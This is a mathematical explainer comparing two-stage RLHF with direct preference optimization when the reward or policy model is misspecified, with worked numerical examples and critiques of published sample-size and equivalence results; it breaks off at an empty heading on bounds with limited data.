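# Two-stage RLHF and direct preference optimization compared when the models are misspecified

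## What do the two methods estimate, and when do they agree?

Two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both adjust a pretrained language model to answer in ways people prefer. Both learn from comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Two-stage RLHF uses the comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores responses, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses without straying far from its starting point. DPO, proposed by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, fits the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

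DPO began as a different way to solve the RLHF problem, and under ideal conditions the two methods have the same solution. The main condition is that the models are flexible enough to represent the truth. Real models have a finite number of parameters and usually aren't flexible enough, so statisticians call them misspecified. The two methods can then produce different policies from the same comparisons, and which one does better depends on which model is misspecified.

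### Comparisons, rewards and the penalty

A policy is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y)$ to every response $y$ to a prompt. The formulas below are for a single prompt, which the notation omits; with many prompts, one averages over them. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that has already learned from examples of good answers. Developers draw pairs of responses from it, or reuse pairs from a similar model, and ask people which response in each pair they prefer.

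Both methods assume that the choices follow a model that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. Every response has a true reward $r^\star(y)$, which the developer cannot observe, and the probability that a person prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r^\star(y_1) - r^\star(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

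Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with true reward 1 and B with true reward 0. People then prefer A with probability $\sigma(1 - 0) \approx 0.731$. The probability would be the same if the rewards were 11 and 10, because it depends only on their difference, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a reward. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

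What should a good policy maximize? High reward alone is a risky target, because a fitted reward model is reliable only for responses like those in its training data, and because a policy that chases reward tends to collapse onto a few answers. Both methods therefore include a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

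The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they separate. The temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. When $r$ is the true reward $r^\star$, $V_{r^\star}(\pi)$ is the regularized value of the policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods by this value, on the ground that both aim to maximize it.

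In the example, let the reference policy give A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and let $\beta = 1$. The reference policy has a value of 0.2. Always answering A gets a reward of 1 but has a penalty of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, for a value of about −0.61. The best policy gives A about 40% of the time and has a value of 0.295.

### Fitting a reward model, then a policy

Two-stage RLHF needs two sets of candidates: a reward class $\mathcal{F}$, the reward functions that the reward model can express, and a policy class $\Pi$, the policies that the language model can express. From comparisons in which people chose $y_i^+$ over $y_i^-$, the reward stage picks the reward function under which those choices were most likely:

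$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{F}} \sum_i \log\sigma\big(r(y_i^+) - r(y_i^-)\big).$$

The policy stage then maximizes the penalized objective against this fitted reward:

$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}} = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} V_{\hat r}(\pi).$$

If people chose A over B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, the fitted reward gap is $\log(731/269) \approx 1$, which matches the true gap. The policy stage then produces the 40% policy.

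The policy stage takes more compute than the reward-model stage because its objective is an average over responses from the policy being trained. Developers therefore sample from the model throughout training and improve it by reinforcement learning, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO). DPO removes this stage by solving its optimization problem analytically.

### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

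For any reward function $r$, define a policy that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{1}{Z_r}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z_r = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z_r$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_r(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z_r$ into the objective and collecting terms gives

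$$V_r(\pi) = \beta\log Z_r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is never positive. The objective therefore reaches its maximum, $\beta\log Z_r$, when $\pi = \pi_r$. In the example, $Z_r = 0.2e + 0.8 \approx 1.344$, so the optimal policy gives A with probability $0.544/1.344 \approx 0.405$. The maximum is $\log Z_r \approx 0.295$, which matches the value found above.

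The KL term is smallest at $\pi_r$, but $\pi_r$ is the solution only if the policy class $\Pi$ contains it. A class that contains every distribution over responses guarantees this for every possible reward. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a class tabular, because it amounts to a table with a free entry for each prompt and response. They trace DPO's weakness to the assumption that $\Pi$ contains $\pi_r$, and point out that a neural network has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries. When $\Pi$ lacks $\pi_r$, RLHF's policy stage still has a well-defined answer. By the identity above, it returns the member of $\Pi$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, which Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe as a projection of $\pi_r$ onto the policy class.

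Rafailov and colleagues take the formula in its ideal form and run it backwards. Applied to the true reward and its optimal policy $\pi^\star = \pi_{r^\star}$, it reads

$$r^\star(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

$Z$ is a sum over all possible responses, and nobody can compute it for a language model. But it is the same number for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels from any difference between two rewards. The Bradley–Terry probability of a preference then depends only on the optimal policy and the reference policy. Replacing the unknown $\pi^\star$ by a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and asking which parameters $\theta$ make the observed choices most likely yields the DPO loss:

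$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\sum_i \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-)}\right).$$

In the two-response example, minimizing this loss on the same 1,000 comparisons sets the difference inside the brackets to 1. With $\beta = 1$, this gives $\pi(A)/\pi(B) = e \times 0.2/0.8 \approx 0.68$, so $\pi(A) \approx 0.405$. DPO gives the same policy as RLHF without fitting a separate score for A or B.

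### The implicit reward and the four cases

The DPO loss is the reward-stage loss of RLHF with one substitution. Where RLHF has a free-standing reward $r(y)$, DPO has

$$\hat r_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

the implicit reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$. (Shi and colleagues call it the surrogate reward.) It is positive for responses that the policy has made more likely than they were under the reference policy and negative for those that it has made less likely. For the 40% policy the implicit rewards are 0.705 for A and −0.295 for B, which differ by exactly 1 and sit 0.295 below the true rewards. That shift is $\beta\log Z$, and it does no harm.

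Collecting the implicit rewards of all policies in the class gives the implicit reward class,

$$\mathcal{F}_\Pi = \{\hat r_\theta : \pi_\theta\in\Pi\}.$$

DPO therefore also fits a reward model, chosen from $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function is equivalent to the implicit reward of some policy, provided the policy can be any distribution. But for a network with $d$ parameters and $m$ combinations of prompt and response, Gopalan and colleagues describe $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$ as a $d$-dimensional surface in an $m$-dimensional space, with $d$ much smaller than $m$, so most reward functions lie outside it.

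A reward class is realizable if it contains the true reward, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. A policy class is realizable if it contains the optimal policy $\pi^\star$, and since the implicit reward of $\pi^\star$ is the true reward minus $\beta\log Z$, this is the same as saying that $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$ contains the true reward up to a shift. Each class may be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. For unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, Shi and colleagues established what happens to the regularized value in each:

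| | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Policy class lacks the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | Both methods reach the optimum | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may miss it |
| **Reward class lacks the true reward** | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF may miss it | Either method can win; they tie if the reward class equals the implicit reward class |

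Assuming unlimited data separates approximation error from estimation error. Approximation error remains even with unlimited comparisons, because the class does not contain the right answer. If a policy class in the running example could give A at most 30% of the time, no amount of data would bring it to 40%. Estimation error comes from having too few comparisons. If people had judged only 100 pairs and happened to choose A in 80 of them, the fitted gap in reward would be $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ instead of 1, and both methods would give A half the time, even though both classes contain the right answer. More data would correct this error. Sample-size bounds describe how quickly that happens for each method, and *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) gives such bounds for linear rewards and log-linear policies.

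### Two agreement results

The top left cell of the table, where both methods reach the optimum, is the simplest to prove. Suppose we have unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn from the reference policy. If people prefer $y_1$ in a pair with probability $p$, a model that predicts $q$ has expected log-likelihood $p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = p$. A reward class that contains $r^\star$ can match these probabilities for every pair at once. Because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, matching the probabilities means matching the reward differences, so the fitted reward equals $r^\star$ up to a constant. The policy stage then maximizes the true regularized value over a class that contains $\pi^\star$, and returns $\pi^\star$. By the same argument, DPO's implicit reward must equal $r^\star$ up to a constant, so $\pi_\theta(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)e^{r^\star(y)/\beta}$,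 and only $\pi^\star$ has that form.

A less obvious agreement does not need either class to be right. Suppose that $\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{F}_\Pi$ up to shifts. RLHF's reward stage and DPO then minimize the same loss, on the same data, over the same set of functions. Setting ties aside, they select the same function, so $\hat r = \hat r_{\text{DPO}}$ up to a constant. RLHF still has its policy stage to run. But the reward it now faces is $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, for which $Z_r = 1$ and $\pi_r = \pi_{\text{DPO}}$, and the identity from the derivation becomes

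$$V_{\hat r}(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{DPO}}).$$

The maximum is zero, at $\pi = \pi_{\text{DPO}}$, which belongs to $\Pi$ because DPO chose it from there. The two methods therefore return the same policy. The proof doesn't use the true reward, so the result holds even when both classes are misspecified, and it holds for any number of comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues published this result first, in a slightly different form. They define a policy's implicit reward as its log probability, without dividing by the reference policy, and set $\beta = 1$. They prove that RLHF and direct maximum likelihood coincide when the reward class is the set of these implicit rewards and an entropy bonus (a reward for spreading probability widely) replaces the KL penalty. With a reference policy, the DPO solution is the reference policy times the solution without one. The policy class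 may not contain that product, so they assume that it contains both solutions. Shi and colleagues define the implicit reward as the log ratio. Their condition $\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{F}_\Pi$ therefore already accounts for the reference policy, and they don't need the extra assumption.

A three-response example shows the agreement at work between two wrong models. Let C and D have true reward 1 and E have true reward 0, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$. Suppose that the reward model and the policy can only express evenly spaced scores, $w$ for C, 0 for D and $-w$ for E. No value of $w$ fits, since C and D should tie while D should beat E. With all three pairs compared equally often, the likelihood is highest at $w \approx 0.489$, and both methods return the same policy:

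| | C | D | E | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both RLHF and DPO | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.736 |
| Best policy in the class ($w \approx 0.43$) | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.737 |
| Optimal policy | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.763 |

The two methods can therefore agree without being correct. Both miss the optimum, and they also slightly miss the best policy in the class, because they fit $w$ by maximizing likelihood rather than regularized value.

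The result also requires both methods to train on the same pairs. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO selects the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The weights don't matter when the class is correctly specified, because a perfect fit is optimal under any weighting, but when it is misspecified, the selected reward depends on them. In the example, comparing only C with D gives $w = 0$, and comparing only D with E gives $w = 1$. RLHF trained on the first dataset would return the uniform policy, while DPO trained on the second would choose C two thirds of the time, even though both methods use the same class.

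The two methods must also use the same temperature $\beta$ to agree, even when their model classes are correctly specified. In the two-response example, RLHF with $\beta = 0.5$ would give A about 65% of the time, compared with 40% for DPO with $\beta = 1$. Each policy is optimal for its own penalty.

### Why the classes differ in practice

In RLHF, the reward model can be much smaller than the policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes policies of up to 175 billion parameters trained against reward models of only 6 billion. The smaller reward model saved a lot of computation. OpenAI's researchers had also found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable for initializing PPO's value function, which estimates expected reward.

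Shi and colleagues interpret these sizes as a clear disparity in what the two models can represent. That is plausible, but parameter counts are a rough guide. If the true reward is simple, a 6-billion-parameter model may represent it fully, in which case the reward class is correctly specified despite the model's size. The optimal policy can be harder to represent because it depends on how the reference model would continue each partial response.

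The two classes can also differ when the models are the same size. A reward model reads the whole response and outputs a single number, whereas a policy's implicit reward is a sum of log ratios, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Swamy and colleagues built both from the same starting model with the same data, adding only one linear layer to produce the score, and regarded this as a fairly faithful version of the equal-class setting. The reward models that scored whole responses predicted held-out human choices better than those restricted to token-by-token sums. The experiment does not show whether this difference comes from what the classes contain or from what training finds in them, but in either case the premise of the agreement result does not hold for the trained models.

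Developers often break the other two conditions too. Swamy and colleagues observe that the strongest reward models learn from a wider range of comparisons than the datasets usually used for DPO. Developers also rarely use the same temperature for both methods. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on generating positive film reviews, they varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO, but for PPO they varied a target KL divergence from 3 to 12. They plotted the reward each method achieved at each KL divergence from the reference policy, which allows a fair comparison without a common $\beta$.

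## How many comparisons does each method need when its model is correct?

With correct model classes and unlimited comparisons, two-stage RLHF and DPO produce the same policy. With a limited number, both make estimation errors, and one method's error might shrink faster than the other's. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* bounds these errors for simple model classes. In this setting, RLHF has a real advantage when the policy has more parameters than the reward model. The bounds seem to favour DPO when comparisons are plentiful, but this difference comes from the proofs, because both methods solve the same regression when they use the same features.

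### Linear rewards and log-linear policies

The analysis describes each response by a list of numbers, its features. A reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and a policy turns a weighted sum of $d_P$ features into probabilities:

$$r_\omega(y) = \omega^\top\phi(y), \qquad \pi_\theta(y) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top\psi(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta^\top\psi(y')}}.$$

The feature vectors $\phi(y)$ and $\psi(y)$ have length at most 1. Training chooses the weights $\omega$ and $\theta$, which have length at most $F$ and $B$, respectively. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The developer has $n$ comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model and solves every optimization problem exactly.

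The true reward is linear, so the reward class is correct. The policy class is also correct. The optimal policy is the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r^\star(y)/\beta}$ and rescaled, and it is log-linear because the reference policy is log-linear and every reward feature is a weighted sum of policy features.

The bounds concern a policy's plain value, which is its expected true reward with no penalty. Let $G(\pi)$ be the gap between the plain value of $\pi$ and the best plain value, and let $G_\beta(\pi)$ be the same gap for the regularized value. Both methods aim to maximize the regularized value, so their plain gap includes an extra term, $D(\pi) = G(\pi) - G_\beta(\pi)$, which more data does not remove.

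That term can be large. In the running example, where A has reward 1, B has reward 0 and the reference policy gives A with probability 0.2, always answering A has a plain value of 1. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal regularized policy gives A only 40.5% of the time. Its regularized gap is zero, so its plain gap of 0.595 comes entirely from $D$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy almost always answers A, and $D$ falls to about 0.0002. Shi and colleagues measure regularized value, so their comparison does not include $D$.

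### The two bounds

Theorem 4.1 concerns RLHF. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$G(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = D(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) + \Theta\Bigg(\Lambda_R\sqrt{\lambda F^2 + \frac{\log(6/\delta) + d_R}{n\,S_R^2}}\Bigg).$$

Theorem 4.2 concerns DPO and requires $n$ to be large enough, with a threshold that rises as $\beta$ falls:

$$G(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = D(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) + \Theta\Bigg(\Lambda_P\bigg[\lambda\beta B^2 + \frac{d_P+1}{n\beta}\bigg]\Bigg).$$

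$\Theta$ means the expression is correct up to constant factors in the worst case. The small positive number $\lambda$ keeps the other factors finite. If $\lambda$ is of order $1/n$ and $\beta$ is fixed, the terms containing $\lambda$ shrink at least as fast as the rest. The 1 in $d_P+1$ counts the reference policy's log ratio as an additional input.

$S_R = 1/(2+e^{2F}+e^{-2F})$ is the slope of the logistic function at a reward difference of $2F$, the largest difference the length limits allow. Where the curve is nearly flat, a large change in reward barely changes people's choices, so the choices give little information about the reward.

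$\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$ measure coverage. The first is $\Lambda_R = 1/\sqrt{e_{\min}+\lambda}$, where $e_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a $d_R\times d_R$ matrix. This matrix is the average outer product of the feature differences, where each difference is between the two feature vectors in a pair. If no pair differs in some feature, the comparisons give no information about its weight. Then $e_{\min}$ is zero, and the RLHF bound stays above $F$ however many such comparisons the developer collects. $\Lambda_P$ is the same quantity for policy features, although the proof of Theorem 4.2 produces its square.

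Without these factors, the error is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO. With all constants set to 1, and leaving out $D$:

| $d_R$ | $d_P$ | $n$ | $\beta$ | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Lowering the temperature $\beta$ has two opposing effects on DPO's plain gap. It reduces $D$, which is at most $\beta$ times a KL divergence, but it increases $d_P/(\beta n)$. If that KL divergence is about 1, the sum $\beta + d_P/(\beta n)$ is smallest at $\beta = \sqrt{d_P/n}$. The paper recommends this temperature, which is the 0.1 in the last row. DPO's error is then of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the same form as RLHF's. RLHF's error term does not contain $\beta$, so the paper sets $\beta$ to zero for RLHF, which removes $D$.

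Both recommendations are hard to reconcile with the model classes. The optimal policy's weights are the reference policy's weights plus a term proportional to $1/\beta$. As $n$ grows and the recommended $\beta$ falls, these weights eventually exceed the fixed limit $B$, so the policy class no longer contains the optimal policy. At $\beta = 0$, RLHF's policy stage would need a policy that always gives the top-scoring response, but a log-linear policy with finite weights gives every response some probability.

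The numbers in the table show only how the bounds scale. Two feature vectors of length at most 1 differ by at most 2, so the eigenvalues of the coverage matrix add up to at most 4. With 100 features, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.04, which makes $\Lambda_R$ about 5 or more. With $F = 1$, the factor $1/S_R$ is about 9.5. Together, these two factors raise RLHF's 0.1 to about 4.8, although no plain gap can exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound would fall below 1 only after roughly 230,000 comparisons.

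### Both methods solve the same regression

According to the paper's interpretation, when $d_R = d_P = d$, RLHF does better with few comparisons and DPO does better when $n$ is much larger than $d$. The simplified bounds cross at $n = d/\beta^2$.

To test this, give both models the same features, $\phi = \psi$, and let $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ be the weights of the reference policy. The implicit reward of a policy $\pi_\theta$ is then

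$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top\phi(y) + \text{constant}.$$

This is a linear reward with weights $\omega = \beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. As long as the length limits do not bind, every $\omega$ corresponds to one $\theta$, so the reward class equals the implicit reward class and the agreement result of the previous section applies for any $n$. Both methods fit the same logistic regression, one in terms of $\omega$ and the other in terms of $\theta$. In the first row of the table, where the bounds are 0.1 and 0.01, the two methods return the same policy.

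So why do the bounds differ? Let $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r^\star(y)$ be the error in the fitted reward. The regularized gap is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$, and for small errors

$$G_\beta(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^\star}[e(y)].$$

The reward error is typically of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so its square is of order $d/n$ and the gap is of order $d/(\beta n)$, the rate in Theorem 4.2. RLHF produces the same policy, so it has the same rate.

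The proof of Theorem 4.1 bounds the gap by the difference between the learned and optimal policies times the error in the reward, then replaces the first factor by a constant. This makes the bound much looser when $\beta$ is fixed and $n$ is large, because the two policies are then close, but only a little looser when $\beta$ is small, because a slight error in the reward can then change the policy completely. For both methods, the gap is thus at most of the order of the smaller of $\sqrt{d/n}$ and $d/(\beta n)$, which are equal at $\beta = \sqrt{d/n}$.

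The running example shows the faster rate. With 1,000 comparisons, the fitted reward gap between A and B has a standard error of about 0.071, and an error of that size lowers the regularized value by about 0.0006. With either method, increasing the number of comparisons to 10,000 cuts this loss by a factor of ten, to about 0.00006.

Theorem 4.1 also includes a lower bound that would rule out the faster rate for RLHF. The paper takes this bound from a 2023 theorem by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, which limits how small the plain gap can get for any method that turns comparisons into a policy, including DPO. Theorem 4.1 applies it to the regularized gap, which is what remains after subtracting $D$. The 2023 theorem therefore can't show that RLHF's regularized gap shrinks more slowly than DPO's.

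The paper's results on gradient descent have the same problem. If the reward model and DPO start from matching weights and use the same constant in the learning rate, they pass through the same sequence of fitted rewards. Yet the paper gives an error that shrinks by a factor of $1-1/n$ per step for the reward model and $1-\beta/n$ per step for DPO, which makes DPO appear to need ten times as many steps at $\beta = 0.1$. The two runs match because the paper scales DPO's learning rate by $1/\beta^2$, which cancels two factors of $\beta$. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $\beta$ times the gradient with respect to $\omega$, and converting a change in $\theta$ back into a change in $\omega$ multiplies it by $\beta$ again.

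RLHF can still need fewer comparisons than DPO with the same features if its reward stage uses information that plain maximum likelihood does not use. Shi and colleagues construct such a case, in which the reward depends on only a few features.

### When the policy has more features than the reward

RLHF's advantage in the last row of the table still holds under this test. If the policy has 10,000 features and the reward only 100, DPO estimates 10,000 weights from the comparisons, while RLHF's reward stage estimates 100. The policy stage then computes its 10,000 weights from the fitted reward, without further human judgments.

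When both methods use $\beta = 0.1$, the difference between them is larger than the table shows. The faster rate gives $100/(0.1\times 1{,}000{,}000) = 0.001$ for RLHF, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The ratio is then 100, the same as the ratio of the dimensions, instead of the 10 in the table.

The theorems don't cover rewards with more independent features than the policy, because they assume that every reward feature is a weighted sum of policy features. Under that assumption, a comparison can only show RLHF needing less data than DPO or the same amount. According to the paper, the reward and policy dimensions are likely to be similar for single responses and to differ more in tasks with many steps. If the true reward lies outside the reward class, the paper's bound for RLHF gains a constant that more data can't remove.

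### One label per pair

The paper also compares the methods when $n < d$, which it describes as usual for large language models, and finds that RLHF has the smaller gap. With $d = 100$, $n = 50$ and $\beta = 1$, the simplified bounds are 1.4 for RLHF and 2 for DPO. Both exceed the largest possible plain gap, so we can't use them to tell which method does better.

With so few comparisons, maximum likelihood has a more basic problem. Preference datasets often contain each pair only once, with a single label. Let $z_i$ be the fitted reward of the chosen response in pair $i$ minus that of the rejected one. Both methods minimize

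$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-z_i}\right).$$

Every term of the loss falls as its $z_i$ rises. If some set of weights makes every $z_i$ positive, doubling $\omega$ doubles every $z_i$ and lowers the loss. The loss can come arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so no finite weights maximize the likelihood. Weights that make every $z_i$ positive always exist when the feature differences between the paired responses are linearly independent, which is possible only if $n \le d$.

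Suppose 10,000 prompts each have their own responses A and B, with rewards 1 and 0 as before, and one person judges each pair. People choose A on about 7,310 prompts and B on 2,690. A model that can score every prompt separately will fit all these labels and, trained to the limit, will always answer A on the first group and B on the second. Its average regularized value is about −0.51, compared with 0.2 for the untrained reference policy and 0.295 for the optimal policy. A model that must give A the same advantage on every prompt cannot fit all the labels. Its best estimate of the advantage is $\log(7310/2690) \approx 1$, the true value.

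This happens to RLHF as well as to DPO. A reward model that scores every prompt separately learns an ever larger gap, and the policy stage turns it into the same all-or-nothing policy. The limits $F$ and $B$ in the theorems keep the weights finite, and in practice developers can stop training early.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat the runaway fit as a difference between the methods. Their Theorem 3.5 holds that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

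$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} > -\frac{r^\star(y^+)-r^\star(y^-)}{\beta}.$$

The condition means that the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The running example violates it at $\beta = 1$, where the left side is $\log(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$ and the right side is −1. People prefer A, but the optimal policy gives A only 40% of the time. Both methods still returned exactly that policy from 1,000 comparisons, of which 731 favoured A and 269 favoured B, so the condition is not necessary for recovering the optimal policy.

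Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind DPO holds without the condition, but argue that the optima of DPO and RLHF then differ. The DPO loss on a labelled pair always falls as the policy shifts toward the preferred response, so DPO's optimum is infinite, while RLHF's is finite and may favour the rejected response. This is correct if the same response wins every time the pair appears, but DPO then diverges whether or not the condition holds. To prove that the condition is necessary, they move the optimal RLHF policy slightly toward the preferred response and show that the DPO loss falls. This step never uses the violated condition, so it works equally well for pairs that satisfy the condition. For those pairs, according to the other half of the theorem, DPO and RLHF agree.

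In the proof, RLHF also has the true reward, whereas DPO has only the labels. If RLHF has to fit its reward model to the same labels, its reward gap diverges too, because the loss is the same. The proof therefore compares knowing the reward with estimating it from one label per pair.

The paper's measurements are also inconclusive. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$, 45.5% of the pairs violate the condition. The reward term in the inequality averages 0.20, while the reference policy's log ratios have a standard deviation of 46.7, so the violation rate mostly reflects how often the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

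Yang and colleagues then made the reference policy worse by training it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They compared DPO with their own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss for each pair. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, the margin raised the length-controlled win rate at these three levels from 17.2% to 27.6%, from 15.5% to 27.4% and from 16.0% to 24.3%. The experiment did not include two-stage RLHF, whose penalty would have pulled its policy toward the same poor reference policy.

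## What happens when the reward model cannot express the true reward?

The sample-size bounds assumed that both models could express the truth. Suppose now that only the policy can. The reward class lacks the true reward $r^\star$, while the policy class contains the optimal policy $\pi^\star$. For unlimited comparisons, Proposition 5 of Shi and colleagues gives

$$V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \le V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = \max_{\pi\in\Pi} V_{r^\star}(\pi),$$

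and they construct a case in which the inequality is strict.

DPO reaches the optimum for the same reason as when both classes are correct. RLHF has to fit some other reward $\hat r$. If the policy class contains the policy $\pi_{\hat r}$ that is optimal for this reward, the policy stage returns it, and RLHF loses $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\hat r}\,\|\,\pi^\star)$ in regularized value, which is positive because $\hat r$ and $r^\star$ differ by more than a constant. RLHF can avoid this loss only if the policy class is too small to contain $\pi_{\hat r}$. For example, if the class contained only $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi^\star$, a rough reward might be enough to select $\pi^\star$.

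### A reward model that learns nothing

Shi and colleagues use three responses with true rewards 1, 1 and 0. Call them C, D and E, as in the earlier three-response example, but now put E in the middle. Its feature vector is the midpoint of the other two:

$$\phi(E) = \tfrac12\phi(C) + \tfrac12\phi(D).$$

Suppose the reward depends only on the length of an answer. People like the one-line answer C and the full-page answer D, but not the half-page answer E. A reward that is linear in length must score E between C and D, so it can't rank E below both.

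The reference policy is uniform, so pairs drawn from it compare C with D, C with E and D with E equally often. Let $w$ be the score of C minus the score of E. The score of D minus the score of E is then $-w$. People prefer C to E with probability $p = \sigma(1) \approx 0.731$, and D to E with the same probability. The expected log-likelihood of the two comparisons with E is

$$\big[p\log\sigma(w) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-w)\big] + \big[p\log\sigma(-w) + (1-p)\log\sigma(w)\big] = \log\sigma(w) + \log\sigma(-w).$$

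Comparisons of C with E push $w$ up and comparisons of D with E push it down by the same amount, so $p$ drops out of the sum, which is highest at $w = 0$. Comparisons of C with D are also fit best by $w = 0$, since people choose each of them half the time. The best linear reward is therefore constant, and would be even if the true rewards were 10, 10 and 0, when people would choose C over E 99.995% of the time.

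With a constant reward, the policy stage has only the penalty left to optimize, and it returns the uniform reference policy. That policy earns an average reward of 2/3 and pays no penalty, whatever the temperature. DPO's policy class in this example contains every distribution over the three responses, so DPO finds $\pi^\star$, which is proportional to $e^{r^\star(y)/\beta}$:

| $\beta$ | RLHF: regularized value | DPO: regularized value | DPO: probability of E |
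|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.678 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.763 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.959 | 0.00002 |

The gap is small when the temperature $\beta$ is high, because the penalty keeps even the optimal policy close to the reference. The gap is 0.293 at $\beta = 0.1$ and approaches 1/3 as $\beta$ falls to zero.

A developer could notice this failure before the policy stage. On fresh comparisons, the constant reward has an average loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the same as guessing. DPO's implicit reward has a loss of 0.619, the lowest any model can reach on these noisy choices.

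The linear class only partly explains the result, because it contains a much better reward for this purpose. That reward has $w = 1$ and scores C one point above E and D one point below E. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy stage would turn it into a policy that almost always answers C and has a regularized value of 0.890. Maximum likelihood does not select this reward because its score for D is badly wrong.

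Shi and colleagues derive a different loss for a reward model whose optimal policy is in the policy class. The gradient of the regularized value with respect to the reward parameters matches, up to sign, the gradient of a squared error in reward differences over pairs drawn from $\pi_{\hat r}$, the optimal policy for the fitted reward. With $w = 1$, that policy produces D about twice in a billion responses, so the error in D's reward barely affects the squared error, and the reward difference between C and E is exactly right. About 0.069 of RLHF's loss of 0.293 is therefore unavoidable with a linear reward, and the remaining 0.223 comes from choosing the reward by its likelihood on pairs from the reference policy.

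### Bounds with limited data

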